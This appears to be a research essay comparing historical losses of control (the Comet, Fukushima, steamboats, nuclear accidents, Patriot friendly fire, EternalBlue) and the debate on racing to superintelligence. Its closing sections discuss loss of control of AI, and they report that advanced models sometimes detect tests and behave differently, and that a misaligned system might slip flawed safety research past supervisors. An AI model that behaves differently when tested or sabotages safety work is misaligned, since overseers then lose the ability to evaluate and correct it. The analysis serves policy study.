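TIME's *Comet on the Bench* reports a de Havilland executive's estimate that even if someone found the cause the next day, the company would have lost four to six months. It lost four years, and the redesigned Comet entered service in October 1958, the same month as the Boeing 707. The Douglas DC-8 followed in 1959. Boeing eventually built about a thousand 707s, including a shorter version, and Douglas built 556 DC-8s, while de Havilland built a little over a hundred Comets of all types.

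Boeing might well have beaten de Havilland even if the Comet had not been grounded. Mowery notes that the first Comet had only 36 seats and cost more to run than the propeller-driven DC-6, although airlines could charge extra for its speed. The American jets were much larger and had more powerful engines. Fortune's *The Selling of the 707* (1957) describes Boeing's president considering a commercial jet from about 1947, believing it would have to be big to be profitable. Two years later Boeing was showing Pan American designs with up to 103 seats. Its prototype flew in July 1954, three months after the Comet's final grounding, which was too soon for Boeing to have been waiting for de Havilland to fail. Boeing had also learned to build large jets by designing bombers for the US Air Force.

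This argument is strong for the first Comet but weaker for its successors. Pan American had ordered a larger version, and airliners improve a lot after they enter service. By Mowery's figures, operating costs per seat-mile on the big American jets fell by about a third between 1960 and 1965, and Douglas stretched the DC-8 from 123 seats to 251. Because of the crashes, de Havilland lost the years in which it could have made such improvements with no competing jet in service. Britain probably lost its head start as a result, but it is much less clear that it lost a market it would otherwise have kept.

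Boeing also learned from the crashes. According to *De Havilland Comet*, by the British aerospace trade association ADS, investigators shared their findings worldwide, and engineers from Boeing and de Havilland visited each other. Boeing thus learned at little expense what Britain had learned by losing lives, aircraft and time. Jackson expects late adopters of AI to benefit in the same way.

Such lessons are of limited help, however. Rosenberg argues in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that new uncertainties appear once a technology is in use, and that about 80 per cent of research and development spending goes on improving existing products. He disagrees with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who tended to treat imitation as easy because the pioneer has already resolved the big uncertainties. Boeing could use what it learned about metal fatigue because it already had a jet and the engineers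 to improve it. A country with no comparable industry would have gained little from the same report.

### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

The Comet accidents removed one aircraft model from service, but an accident at one Japanese power station led to the shutdown of almost an entire industry. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, and three of them melted down. Japan had 54 reactors at the time, which supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. Over the next 14 months the others stopped, many of them for routine inspections, and could not restart without official and local approval. By May 2012 none was running. Two restarted and ran for about a year, but Japan then had no nuclear power until August 2015. By the end of 2024 only 14 reactors had restarted.

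Japan replaced the lost electricity mainly by burning imported gas, oil and coal. Its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry put the extra cost at about ¥3.6 trillion in the 2013 fiscal year, or roughly 0.7 per cent of national output. In 2011 the country had its first annual trade deficit since 1980, though only partly because of the reactor shutdowns. Its total bill for imported fuel rose by about ¥10 trillion between 2010 and 2013, mostly because of higher world prices and a weaker yen.

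Most of the ¥3.6 trillion went to replacing power from reactors that the tsunami had not wrecked. Jackson's net benefit includes this kind of cost, but a country can partly choose how much of it to pay. Keeping the reactors off was not obviously a mistake, because the authorities had just badly misjudged the tsunami risk and nobody could be sure what else they had missed.

The fuel bill also gives a rough idea of what the reactors had been worth. In 2016 the government estimated that compensation, decontamination and dismantling the plant would cost about ¥21.5 trillion, equal to six years of the fuel savings Japan had given up. Japan had been running commercial reactors since 1966, though the savings were smaller in earlier decades, when there were fewer reactors and fuel was often cheaper. The comparison also leaves out the cost of building the reactors, but it suggests that even a terrible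 accident need not cancel everything a country has gained from a technology.

Some of Japan's rivals escaped most of the economic cost of the Fukushima accident. South Korea, whose manufacturers compete with Japan's in cars and electronics, kept most of its reactors running. Regulators elsewhere checked their plants for similar weaknesses without having suffered a meltdown. But Japan's demand for gas helped push up the price that South Korea and other importers paid, and Germany permanently closed eight reactors within months of the accident. Germany's closures show that an accident can impose economic costs on rivals through their politics, even when it does them no physical harm. The accident did not cause Japan to lose its place as the world's second-largest economy, because China had already overtaken it in 2010.

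### Steamboats on American rivers

A country can have frequent accidents with a technology without losing its advantage, as the United States did with the steamboat. On the Mississippi and its tributaries, builders favoured high-pressure engines, which were lighter and cheaper than low-pressure ones but more likely to explode. The US Commissioner of Patents counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, about seven a year, which killed some 2,560 people and destroyed roughly $3 million worth of property.

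Steamboats nevertheless transformed the American interior. Flatboats could drift downstream with cargo, but taking one upstream meant months of rowing, poling and hauling. The economic historians Erik Haites, James Mak and Gary Walton estimate that shipping 100 pounds of freight from New Orleans up to Louisville cost about $5 before 1820 and about 25 cents in the 1850s. Farmers and merchants far inland could now afford goods that had once been too expensive to bring upriver.

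Property losses averaged less than $100,000 a year, about the price of a few steamboats, and by the 1840s the rivers carried hundreds of them. In monetary terms, this was Jackson's first scenario, in which accidents are frequent but cost little compared with the benefits. The total excludes the value of the lives lost, about 80 a year, and placing a high enough value on them could change the conclusion.

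Control over steamboat boilers improved slowly. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, which required inspectors to test boilers and license engineers. Explosions continued, and the worst, on the *Sultana* in 1865, killed more than 1,100 people. The country kept its steamboats in service throughout, while it worked out why boilers burst.

### Why the outcomes differed

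| | Comet | Japanese reactors | Steamboats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the cost | Mostly de Havilland, BOAC and the passengers | Mostly Japan, with some cost to others through gas prices and politics | American passengers, crews and boat owners |
| Whether rivals learned | Yes, and Boeing was ready to use the lesson | Yes, by checking their own reactors | It mattered little, since no foreign rival competed for the traffic |
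| Substitute | Propeller aircraft, then American jets | Imported fuel | Nothing nearly as good upstream until the railways |

In all three cases the country that had the accident bore most of the losses, so this alone can't explain why Britain lost its lead while America grew richer. The available substitutes explain more of the difference. When the Comet stopped flying, airlines could go back to propeller aircraft and later buy jets from Boeing, so De Havilland's lost sales could become sales for its rivals. TIME reported rumours that two Australian airlines might replace their Comets with American propeller planes. Japan's substitute kept electricity flowing, but much of the money went to countries that export fuel. American merchants had no good alternative to the steamboat, so they kept using it and their country kept benefiting.

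A technology's lack of substitutes is an advantage only while its accidents cost little. If boiler explosions had destroyed as much wealth as steamboats created, merchants with no other way to ship their goods would have had to bear the losses or stop shipping. A substitute limits the damage in such cases, even if it comes from a foreign supplier.

A business whose AI agent fails can often switch to another company's model, so a disaster at one leading AI developer might drive customers to its competitors, as the Comet's crashes did, rather than leave demand largely intact, as steamboat explosions did. Britain had no other jet airliner to offer the Comet's customers in 1954, but if most of an AI developer's customers switched to another domestic firm, the country would lose little of the business.

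## How loss of control affects military advantage

Loss of control over a weapon does not always end a state's military lead. The United States had at least 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, and they did not make it fall behind the Soviet Union. Even so, one might expect loss of control to end a state's lead more often in a military race than in an economic one. An airline that distrusted the Comet could fly another aircraft, but a general who distrusts a weapon in the middle of a war often has no replacement, and the enemy will exploit the gap.

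### Danzig's argument about superiority

In the 2018 CNAS report *Technology Roulette*, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig expects AI, synthetic biology and autonomous weapons to produce accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects" because they are complex, opaque and novel, and interact with one another. Emergent effects arise from the way a system's parts interact, even if each part works as designed. In Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), Danzig gives the outbreak of the First World War as an example. Germany's mobilisation plans were so tightly linked that when the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without also fighting France, his generals told him no.

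Danzig accepts the usual case for military superiority, that it deters attack, but points out that deterrence works only on people who are deciding whether to attack. Fear of retaliation may restrain a hostile government, but it can't prevent a software fault. A state could double its lead and have just as many accidents as before, or more if it did so by fielding many new systems.

Rivals also copy American technology. Danzig thinks technology almost always spreads soon after it is invented, and that many of those who copy it from the United States will care less about safety or have less money for it. The United States would then face their accidents as well as its own, since a pathogen or computer virus that escapes from a rival's laboratory can cross borders. So he expects the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk of losing control, by an amount nobody can reliably estimate.

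Armed forces often answer such worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop", a person who makes the final decision to use force. Danzig considers this safeguard of "little and declining benefit". A missile crew sees the enemy missile only as a symbol that a computer has put on a screen. If the computer is wrong, the crew may have no independent way to find out. In July 2025 Danzig told the interviewer Jordan Schneider, in *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, that the same is true of a president responding to a nuclear attack. The president has perhaps 30 minutes and relies on satellites and computer models that he probably doesn't understand.

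Danzig concedes that a president could still ask whether an attack makes sense at that moment. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, did something similar in 1983 when his satellite warning system reported five American missiles. He judged it a false alarm, partly because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Petrov's case suggests that people are a better safeguard when they have information the machine lacks and time to think about it.

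Danzig's argument is about security and doesn't imply that accidents help a rival. He recommends that the United States work with its opponents to improve their control over their own weapons, which makes sense only if much of the harm from accidents is shared.

He has since turned to AI and computer security, the subject of his RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* (Danzig, 2025). In the interview he described the first-mover advantage in this field as "significant but perishable". The first country to get a powerful AI system for finding software flaws can repair its own networks before others attack them, or it can plant hidden tools in a rival's. He therefore wants the Pentagon to adopt AI much faster. He still worries about accidents, though, particularly ones that look like attacks. If a rival's AI system broke into American networks, Washington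 might not know whether the rival had ordered this or lost control of the system, and retaliating could turn an accident into a war that hurt both countries.

### Always and never

Danzig presents the safeguards on nuclear weapons as a model for newer technologies. Leaders want a nuclear weapon always to work when they order its use and never to work otherwise. These aims conflict, a problem the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Rivals have less to fear from a weapon that might fail when ordered, but one that might go off without an order could destroy one of the state's own cities or start a war.

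From the early 1960s the United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that open only with a code. The locks would stop a thief or a rogue officer from using a weapon, but they would also stop a loyal officer from retaliating if an attack on Washington killed everyone who could send the code. A government can guard against that by giving commanders the codes or the authority in advance, but then more people are able to start a nuclear war by mistake.

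In the mid-1960s, a safety device disabled much of the American nuclear deterrent at sea. To prevent an accidental nuclear explosion, the designers of the Polaris submarine missile's warhead put a wire into its core, which a small motor would pull out before the warhead went off. In storage the wires became brittle and could break. Later estimates suggest that for a time perhaps three-quarters of the warheads of one version would not have exploded. The Soviet Union didn't know this, so the missiles presumably went on deterring it.

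In its early decades, the American nuclear weapons programme mostly put reliability ahead of safety. Elise Rowan writes in a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015) that concern about whether the weapons would work "trumped safety". Almost all the known cases in which a warhead nearly exploded by accident date from that time.

### Thirty-two accidents, or many more

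The US Defense Department lists 32 nuclear weapon accidents, or "Broken Arrows", between 1950 and 1980. Eric Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of these accidents, calls the number arbitrary in Drollette's *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023). By his count, 16 of the 32 could not have led to a nuclear explosion, in some cases because the bomb had no nuclear core. The list also leaves out worse events, such as one in January 1961 at Lakenheath in England, when a fighter aircraft mistakenly dropped its fuel tanks on the runway. The burning fuel engulfed a hydrogen bomb beneath the aircraft before firefighters put out the fire. The American and British governments denied the accident.

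Schlosser also obtained a declassified document that lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents between July 1957 and March 1967, or roughly two a week. Two leading safety engineers at Sandia, a laboratory that helped design the weapons, had never seen it. Many entries are trivial. Schlosser believes there were hundreds, possibly thousands, of serious incidents, but the total depends heavily on what counts as serious, and ground crews rarely recorded routine mistakes.

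The best-known accident, which is on the official list, happened in January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. Three of the four switches meant to keep one of the bombs from exploding failed in the break-up and the crash. The last switch, a simple device, worked, but others of the same type later turned out to be defective.

The United States kept its position despite these accidents, mainly because none caused a nuclear explosion. It had about 31,000 nuclear weapons in 1967, so it could lose a few in crashes without being noticeably weakened. Secrecy also limited the political damage, since allies had no reason to close a base over an accident they didn't know about. The Soviet Union probably had accidents too, though this is only Schlosser's guess, based on the country's high rate of industrial accidents. Any Soviet losses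 would have offset American ones.

The accidents forced one military concession. After two more B-52s crashed with hydrogen bombs on board, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air. It gave up little, because by then it had missiles in silos and submarines that could survive a surprise attack. Without the missiles, it might have kept the bombers flying and accepted the risk of more crashes.

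Luck is also part of the explanation. If the last switch at Goldsboro had failed, a bomb of nearly four megatons would have exploded in North Carolina. The United States would have suffered most of the harm alone, unless its leaders had mistaken the explosion for a Soviet attack. They did receive false warnings of attack, as in 1979, when a training tape made the early-warning computers show a massive Soviet launch. A war started by such a mistake would have devastated both countries, so it would not have given the Soviet Union an advantage either.

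### The Patriot in Iraq

Conventional weapons fail in combat often enough to show more directly what harm a loss of control does. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) points out that the American Patriot air defence system is one of several weapons that have for decades been able to choose and engage targets without a person firing each shot. In a 2017 paper for CNAS, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, describes its two modes: semi-automatic, which keeps the operator in the loop, and automatic, which is a big jump beyond that.

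On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy's and fired a missile at it, injuring no one. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Army had ordered its batteries out of automatic mode after the first accident, but according to Breaking Defense one unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on.

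People had several chances to prevent these deaths. Those who shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, according to a British inquiry cited in *Machine Failing* (2024). The Register (2004) reports that British investigators also blamed inexperienced operators who relied heavily on the technology, and a failure of the signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. Before the F/A-18 was shot down, the battery notified the air defence headquarters, where staff also classified the jet as a missile, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

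*Machine Failing* counts three of the Patriot's 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, as friendly fire. But in one of the three, the Patriot was the target. Patriot batteries fired in the other 11 engagements, and two of those, or 18 per cent, were friendly fire, which is still a terrible rate.

The proportion is so high partly because there were very few enemy missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system that correctly recognised 99.9 per cent of those flights would still mistake about 41 of them for enemies, more than four for every missile engaged. The operators had trained to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was dangerous in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

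Even so, the task force judged the Patriot "a substantial success" as a missile defence. It probably hit all nine missiles, and none of them caused damage or deaths. The coalition was clearly better off with a Patriot that sometimes shot at friendly aircraft than with no Patriot. But the friendly fire reduced this advantage. It killed three people and destroyed two aircraft, and pilots' fear of flying near the batteries may have added to the loss.

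Iraq could not exploit these problems. If an enemy had fired hundreds of missiles at once, taking the batteries out of automatic mode might have let some through, while leaving them in that mode might have brought down more friendly aircraft. A weapon that commanders can't fully trust will probably be a greater disadvantage against a stronger opponent, which leaves people less time to check what the weapon is doing.

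*Machine Failing* also disputes the idea, suggested by Perrow's theory, that such accidents are inevitable. Before the war, the identification signal had worked badly in exercises, and testers had found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles. The article blames the way the Army bought software. The manufacturer, Raytheon, wrote it to a fixed specification, and soldiers tested it only when it was too late to change the design. In 1991, a known timing error kept a Patriot from intercepting an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers had already written a fix but treated it as a low priority. That was a failure of "always", whereas the 2003 shootdowns were failures of "never". If accidents like these are preventable, a state can gain an advantage over rivals by involving soldiers earlier than they do in software design.

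In this case the fix was slow. Congress demanded that the Army report annually until it solved the friendly-fire problem, according to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*.

### EternalBlue

If a state loses exclusive control of a weapon, others can also use that weapon against it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw it had found in Microsoft Windows. The *Washington Post* reported that the agency used the tool for more than five years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it.

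In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The United States and Britain attribute the attack to North Korea. Britain's health department estimated the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million. The risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated the worldwide cost at about $4 billion, and other estimates go up to $8 billion.

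NotPetya followed in June. Both governments attribute it to Russia's armed forces, which aimed it at Ukraine. It soon spread to multinational companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The usual damage figure, more than $10 billion, is a White House estimate that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Andy Greenberg of *Wired* in 2018. The corporate losses that Greenberg listed add up to a little over $2 billion, so most of the total rests on an assessment that outsiders can't check. EternalBlue accounts for only part of the damage, because NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it spread to computers that already had Microsoft's patch.

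Both attacks fit Danzig's claim that powerful tools soon reach less careful users. His report reproduces a checklist for new technologies from IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, which includes the question of whether the country would regret having developed a technology if someone leaked, stole or copied it. The answer isn't obvious for EternalBlue, because the public doesn't know how valuable the secrets stolen with it over five years were. Rivals may also get such tools without stealing them. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group widely linked to China had used versions of NSA tools a year before the leak, possibly after studying an NSA attack and copying what it found.

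Russia also lost operational control of NotPetya, which spread far beyond Ukraine and reached Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. But American and European companies suffered much more, so Russia's position relative to its rivals may well have improved. Western sanctions cost Russia some money, though probably much less than $10 billion. A state can evidently lose control of a weapon and still gain on its rivals if they are more exposed to it.

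### How far doubts slow adoption

The risk of losing control can also weaken an army before any accident, if commanders refuse to use a technology they don't trust. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Steckler (2026) uses autonomous drones to study what slows the American armed forces' adoption of AI. Steckler is a former Army aviation officer and draws on his own experience and on interviews.

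He finds eight barriers. Doubts about reliability matter directly to four of them:

- the technology's own limits, since the best object-detection models perform about 30 per cent worse on the small computers that drones can carry;
- testing, which can take years for expensive systems;
- integration into units that have to trust the machines;
- human oversight of the use of force.

Culture, bureaucracy, industry and politics (including disputes between the Pentagon and AI firms) would slow the adoption of autonomous drones even if the drones worked perfectly. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to deliver thousands of them within two years. It delivered only hundreds, which Steckler attributes mainly to purchasing rules and weak manufacturing capacity.

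The clearest case of distrust is from 2024, when the US Navy was fighting the Houthis in Yemen. A warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. This is one anecdote from an unnamed official, and the captain may have been right to wait.

Ukraine's armed forces take more risks. They have cut testing and approval for drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. If a drone fails, "we simply stop using it", a soldier told Steckler. They can take these risks because the drones are cheap and a person still flies them. AI guidance that costs about $300 per drone has raised the share that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Yet Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, because fully autonomous drones remain less reliable than people.

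Unreliability delays adoption most when a failure would be expensive or deadly for the side using the technology. The US Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew in 2013 but was not cleared for operations until 2019. Accidents grounded it for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

Less testing wouldn't necessarily speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 per cent. Steckler warns that this could discourage adoption, because soldiers are less willing to rely on weapons that nobody has properly tested. Replicator's main drone had performed poorly in Ukraine, where Russian jamming was worse than anything in its initial tests. If Steckler is right, an army that improves control may field useful autonomous weapons sooner than one that doesn't.

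### When giving up control strengthens a threat

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued that loss of control can sometimes be an asset. A rival may not believe a threat that a state could call off at the last moment, but it has to take the threat seriously if the state has given up the ability to call it off.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling applied this to nuclear weapons with what he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose states A and B would each lose 100 in a nuclear war. If B seized an ally of A's, B would gain 4 and A would lose 10. A threatens war, but B doesn't believe it, because A would rather lose 10 than 100. So A creates a 5 per cent chance of war, which neither side can fully control, for as long as B keeps up the pressure. It might send its troops into a crowded border zone where a skirmish could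 escalate.

B now faces an expected loss of 5 for a gain of 4, so it does better to back down. A is willing to run the risk, because an expected loss of 5 is less than the 10 it would otherwise lose. The threat works only if the risk is between about 4 and 10 per cent. If the risk is lower, B will accept it. If it's higher, A would rather give up the ally than run it, and B will again doubt that A is serious.

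During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid war, but neither fully controlled events. On a single day, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without orders from Moscow, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. Fear of such accidents helped push both leaders towards a settlement. It is less clear that either used the danger deliberately, since they spent much of the crisis trying to get more control over their forces.

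The extreme version of giving up control to deter an enemy is a doomsday machine, which the strategist Herman Kahn described in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). It would automatically destroy all human life if an enemy attacked. Kahn thought such a machine would be frightening and persuasive but rejected it, partly because nobody could control it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds one but switches it on before telling anyone, so it can't deter an attack.

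The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, went into service in the mid-1980s. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but decided to keep people in the launch process. Leaders could switch the system on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it had lost contact with the high command, officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would radio firing orders to the country's missiles. Accounts differ on how much choice the officers would have had.

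Moscow kept Perimeter secret, and most Americans first heard of it in 1993 from Bruce Blair, an American nuclear expert. The secrecy made it almost as useless a threat as the machine in the film. But Perimeter also served to discourage a hasty launch, since a Soviet leader who was confident that retaliation would follow even after his death had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. In Feaver's terms, it strengthened "always" while making "never" easier to respect.

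Loss of control can bring an advantage only if the rival knows about it, which rules out hidden faults like the one in the Polaris warheads. The state must also have chosen and limited it, so that the risk is small enough to accept and ends when the rival backs down. The Goldsboro bomb met none of these conditions, and no Soviet concession would have made its switch safer. A weapon that might fail at any time gives a rival no reason to concede, and a rival that fears the weapon enough may have a reason to strike first.

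AI makes it harder for a government to keep risk within a chosen limit. If Danzig is right that nobody can reliably estimate the risks of complex new systems, a government that meant to run a 5 per cent risk might be running a 50 per cent risk without knowing. Even Jack Shanahan, a general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre and strongly favoured military AI, said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause before using AI.

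## The argument that racing to an uncontrollable AI defeats itself

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays urging the United States to build superintelligence before China. He expected any state with superintelligence to dominate any state without it. If he is right, a government that slows down to make its AI safer risks being dominated by a rival that doesn't. His critics reply that an AI system strong enough to defeat every army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of, so a state could build it first and still not gain the advantage it wanted.

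### The case for racing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". Such an advantage would make coming second much worse. Boeing came second to de Havilland and still took most of the jetliner market, but a state that came second to superintelligence might never catch up, because the winner could stop it from building its own.

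Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain military superiority, then share the benefits with countries that supported the coalition. A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump making the case in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

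A government may choose to race even if it thinks superintelligence might escape its control. Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose racing in *The Manhattan Trap*, but they give an example that shows why a government might do it. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will develop superintelligence, which it considers as bad as a loss of control. A government that cares above all about its own survival will take the 10 per cent risk, even though the risk is to all of humanity.

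The example leaves out some of the dangers of racing. If there were also a 15 per cent chance that China won anyway or attacked to stop the project, the total risk of racing would be 23.5 per cent, and holding back would be safer.

Mateusz, a researcher who studied the debate at the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to run together:

- it is possible to build AI that gives a superpower a decisive strategic advantage;
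- it would be good for the United States to have that advantage;
- the United States could build such AI soon enough to justify the expense;
- trying to build it is the best policy even after rivals react.

Someone could accept that such AI is possible and still think an American attempt to build it would leave the United States worse off.

### The Manhattan Trap

This is roughly what Katzke and Futerman argue. They start from two assumptions that advocates of racing make themselves: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. They don't defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should also accept the following:

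1. AI would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, because otherwise rivals could keep up or intervene.
2. People are most likely to lose control of AI when it improves that fast, and losing control of a system stronger than any army would be catastrophic for the state that built it.
3. Rivals who see such a system coming have reason to steal it, or to attack before it is finished.
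4. Even if the system stays under control, the people who run it could dominate their own country as well as foreign ones.

According to this argument, each side should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and should race only if it expects the other to race. Game theorists call this situation a trust dilemma.

Better security would not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can get into an American project, China can keep pace by copying it. If they can't, China has more reason to attack. The United States could avoid both outcomes if China didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, but then China would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States could try to hide the project, but that would be hard because the data centres would be enormous and use a great deal of electricity. China might also hold off from attacking because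 it expected to win, but only in a race so close that the United States had no lead to use for safety work.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, describe war, loss of control and the concentration of power as three successive barriers that a state must get past to win. If it had an independent 70 per cent chance of getting past each one, it would have about a 34 per cent chance of getting past all three.

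Rendall and colleagues describe a different triple risk, which consists of being overtaken by a rival, provoking a war and losing control. They add the risk of being overtaken because an American project might start a race that isn't yet happening. China does not talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. Public behaviour is weak evidence of a secretive government's plans, but according to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the Review Commission's report cited no evidence that China was seeking a decisive advantage through AGI.

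### Nuclear deterrence after superintelligence

All this assumes that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear-armed state. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AI would cancel nuclear deterrence only if it enabled either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them.

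A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If a strike took 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, it would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. AI might raise the reliability of each step to 99.999 per cent, and the chance of success to 99 per cent, but the attacker could not check that figure before risking retaliation against its cities. The defender could also add decoys or move its weapons according to private coin tosses, which even a superintelligence couldn't predict.

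A perfect missile shield might not be enough either, because nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. A state that feared such a shield could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities or hide them on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Fearon concludes that even a huge lead in AI would not let one nuclear power invade another or dictate to it. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more can therefore outbid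 a stronger one.

He admits that none of these countermeasures would work against AI that could control people's minds on a large scale, but he considers such AI fanciful. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. In their view, people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to rule such weapons out, but it doesn't help a government estimate how likely they are, and the case for racing depends on that estimate.

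There are other reasons to doubt that winning would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues say espionage could make any advantage short-lived, citing *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, which gave it great influence but did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Mateusz points out that the United States also failed to impose its will on Vietnam and Afghanistan, both far weaker than China. A superintelligence might do better than the early atomic bombs, for example by quietly sabotaging rival projects, but that would require a sudden, overwhelming lead, and whether any country could gain one is disputed.

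If Fearon is right, rivals have less to fear from an American superintelligence and less reason to attack it. But his argument gives little reassurance about whether humans could control AI, on which he says he has no considered view. As Mateusz notes, AI might be able to take over or badly destabilise civilisation without being a reliable tool for one state to dominate another. In that case, a state that raced would stand to gain less while running much the same risk.

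### Fast and slow growth

Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would require a sudden jump in what AI can do. If AI improved gradually, the technology would spread across borders, other states would build their own, and states that fell behind would have time to interfere. They acknowledge that a leader might slowly pull away if each advance helped it make the next and rivals could not copy those advances, but they consider this unlikely. The United States, however, restricts chip sales partly in the hope of something similar. If it could keep China short of advanced chips for many years, it might build a large lead without a sudden jump and have more time to work on control. The claim that a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump is therefore one of the weaker parts of their argument.

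A sudden jump might come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system, each doing research at 100 times human speed. Even if all this work made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. Assuming only a tenfold speedup from a million times as much research effort leaves a lot of room for bottlenecks, such as experiments that need scarce chips.

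In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half the participants thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so this is only informed opinion. Fearon doubts that inventions would change the military balance so quickly. An AI system might design a drone swarm in an afternoon, but people would still have to build factories, settle arguments between departments and train soldiers.

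If growth is slow, the danger of a sudden loss of control is smaller, and there is much less reason to race because a latecomer can catch up.

### Keeping control during an intelligence explosion

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence makes people more likely to lose control of it, though they don't estimate how likely. A method that keeps one generation of AI under control may fail on a system many times more capable, and fast growth in capabilities leaves little time to develop a new method. Competition also gives governments a reason to move researchers and money from controlling AI to making it more capable.

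Hendrycks and colleagues think that if people start an intelligence explosion at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default", because nobody could test its later stages without risking disaster. They compare controlling it to steering a large institution, which takes continual correction rather than a one-time solution.

Aschenbrenner was more hopeful, because he expected that the leader could use part of its lead to work on safety. AI might do much of that work, since a system that can automate AI research could presumably automate safety research too. This could succeed if each generation of AI stayed reliable long enough to help people check the next. But a system with subtly wrong goals might produce safety research with subtle flaws, and its human supervisors might miss them. Testing is already becoming harder because, according to Rendall and colleagues, the most advanced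 models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently when they do.

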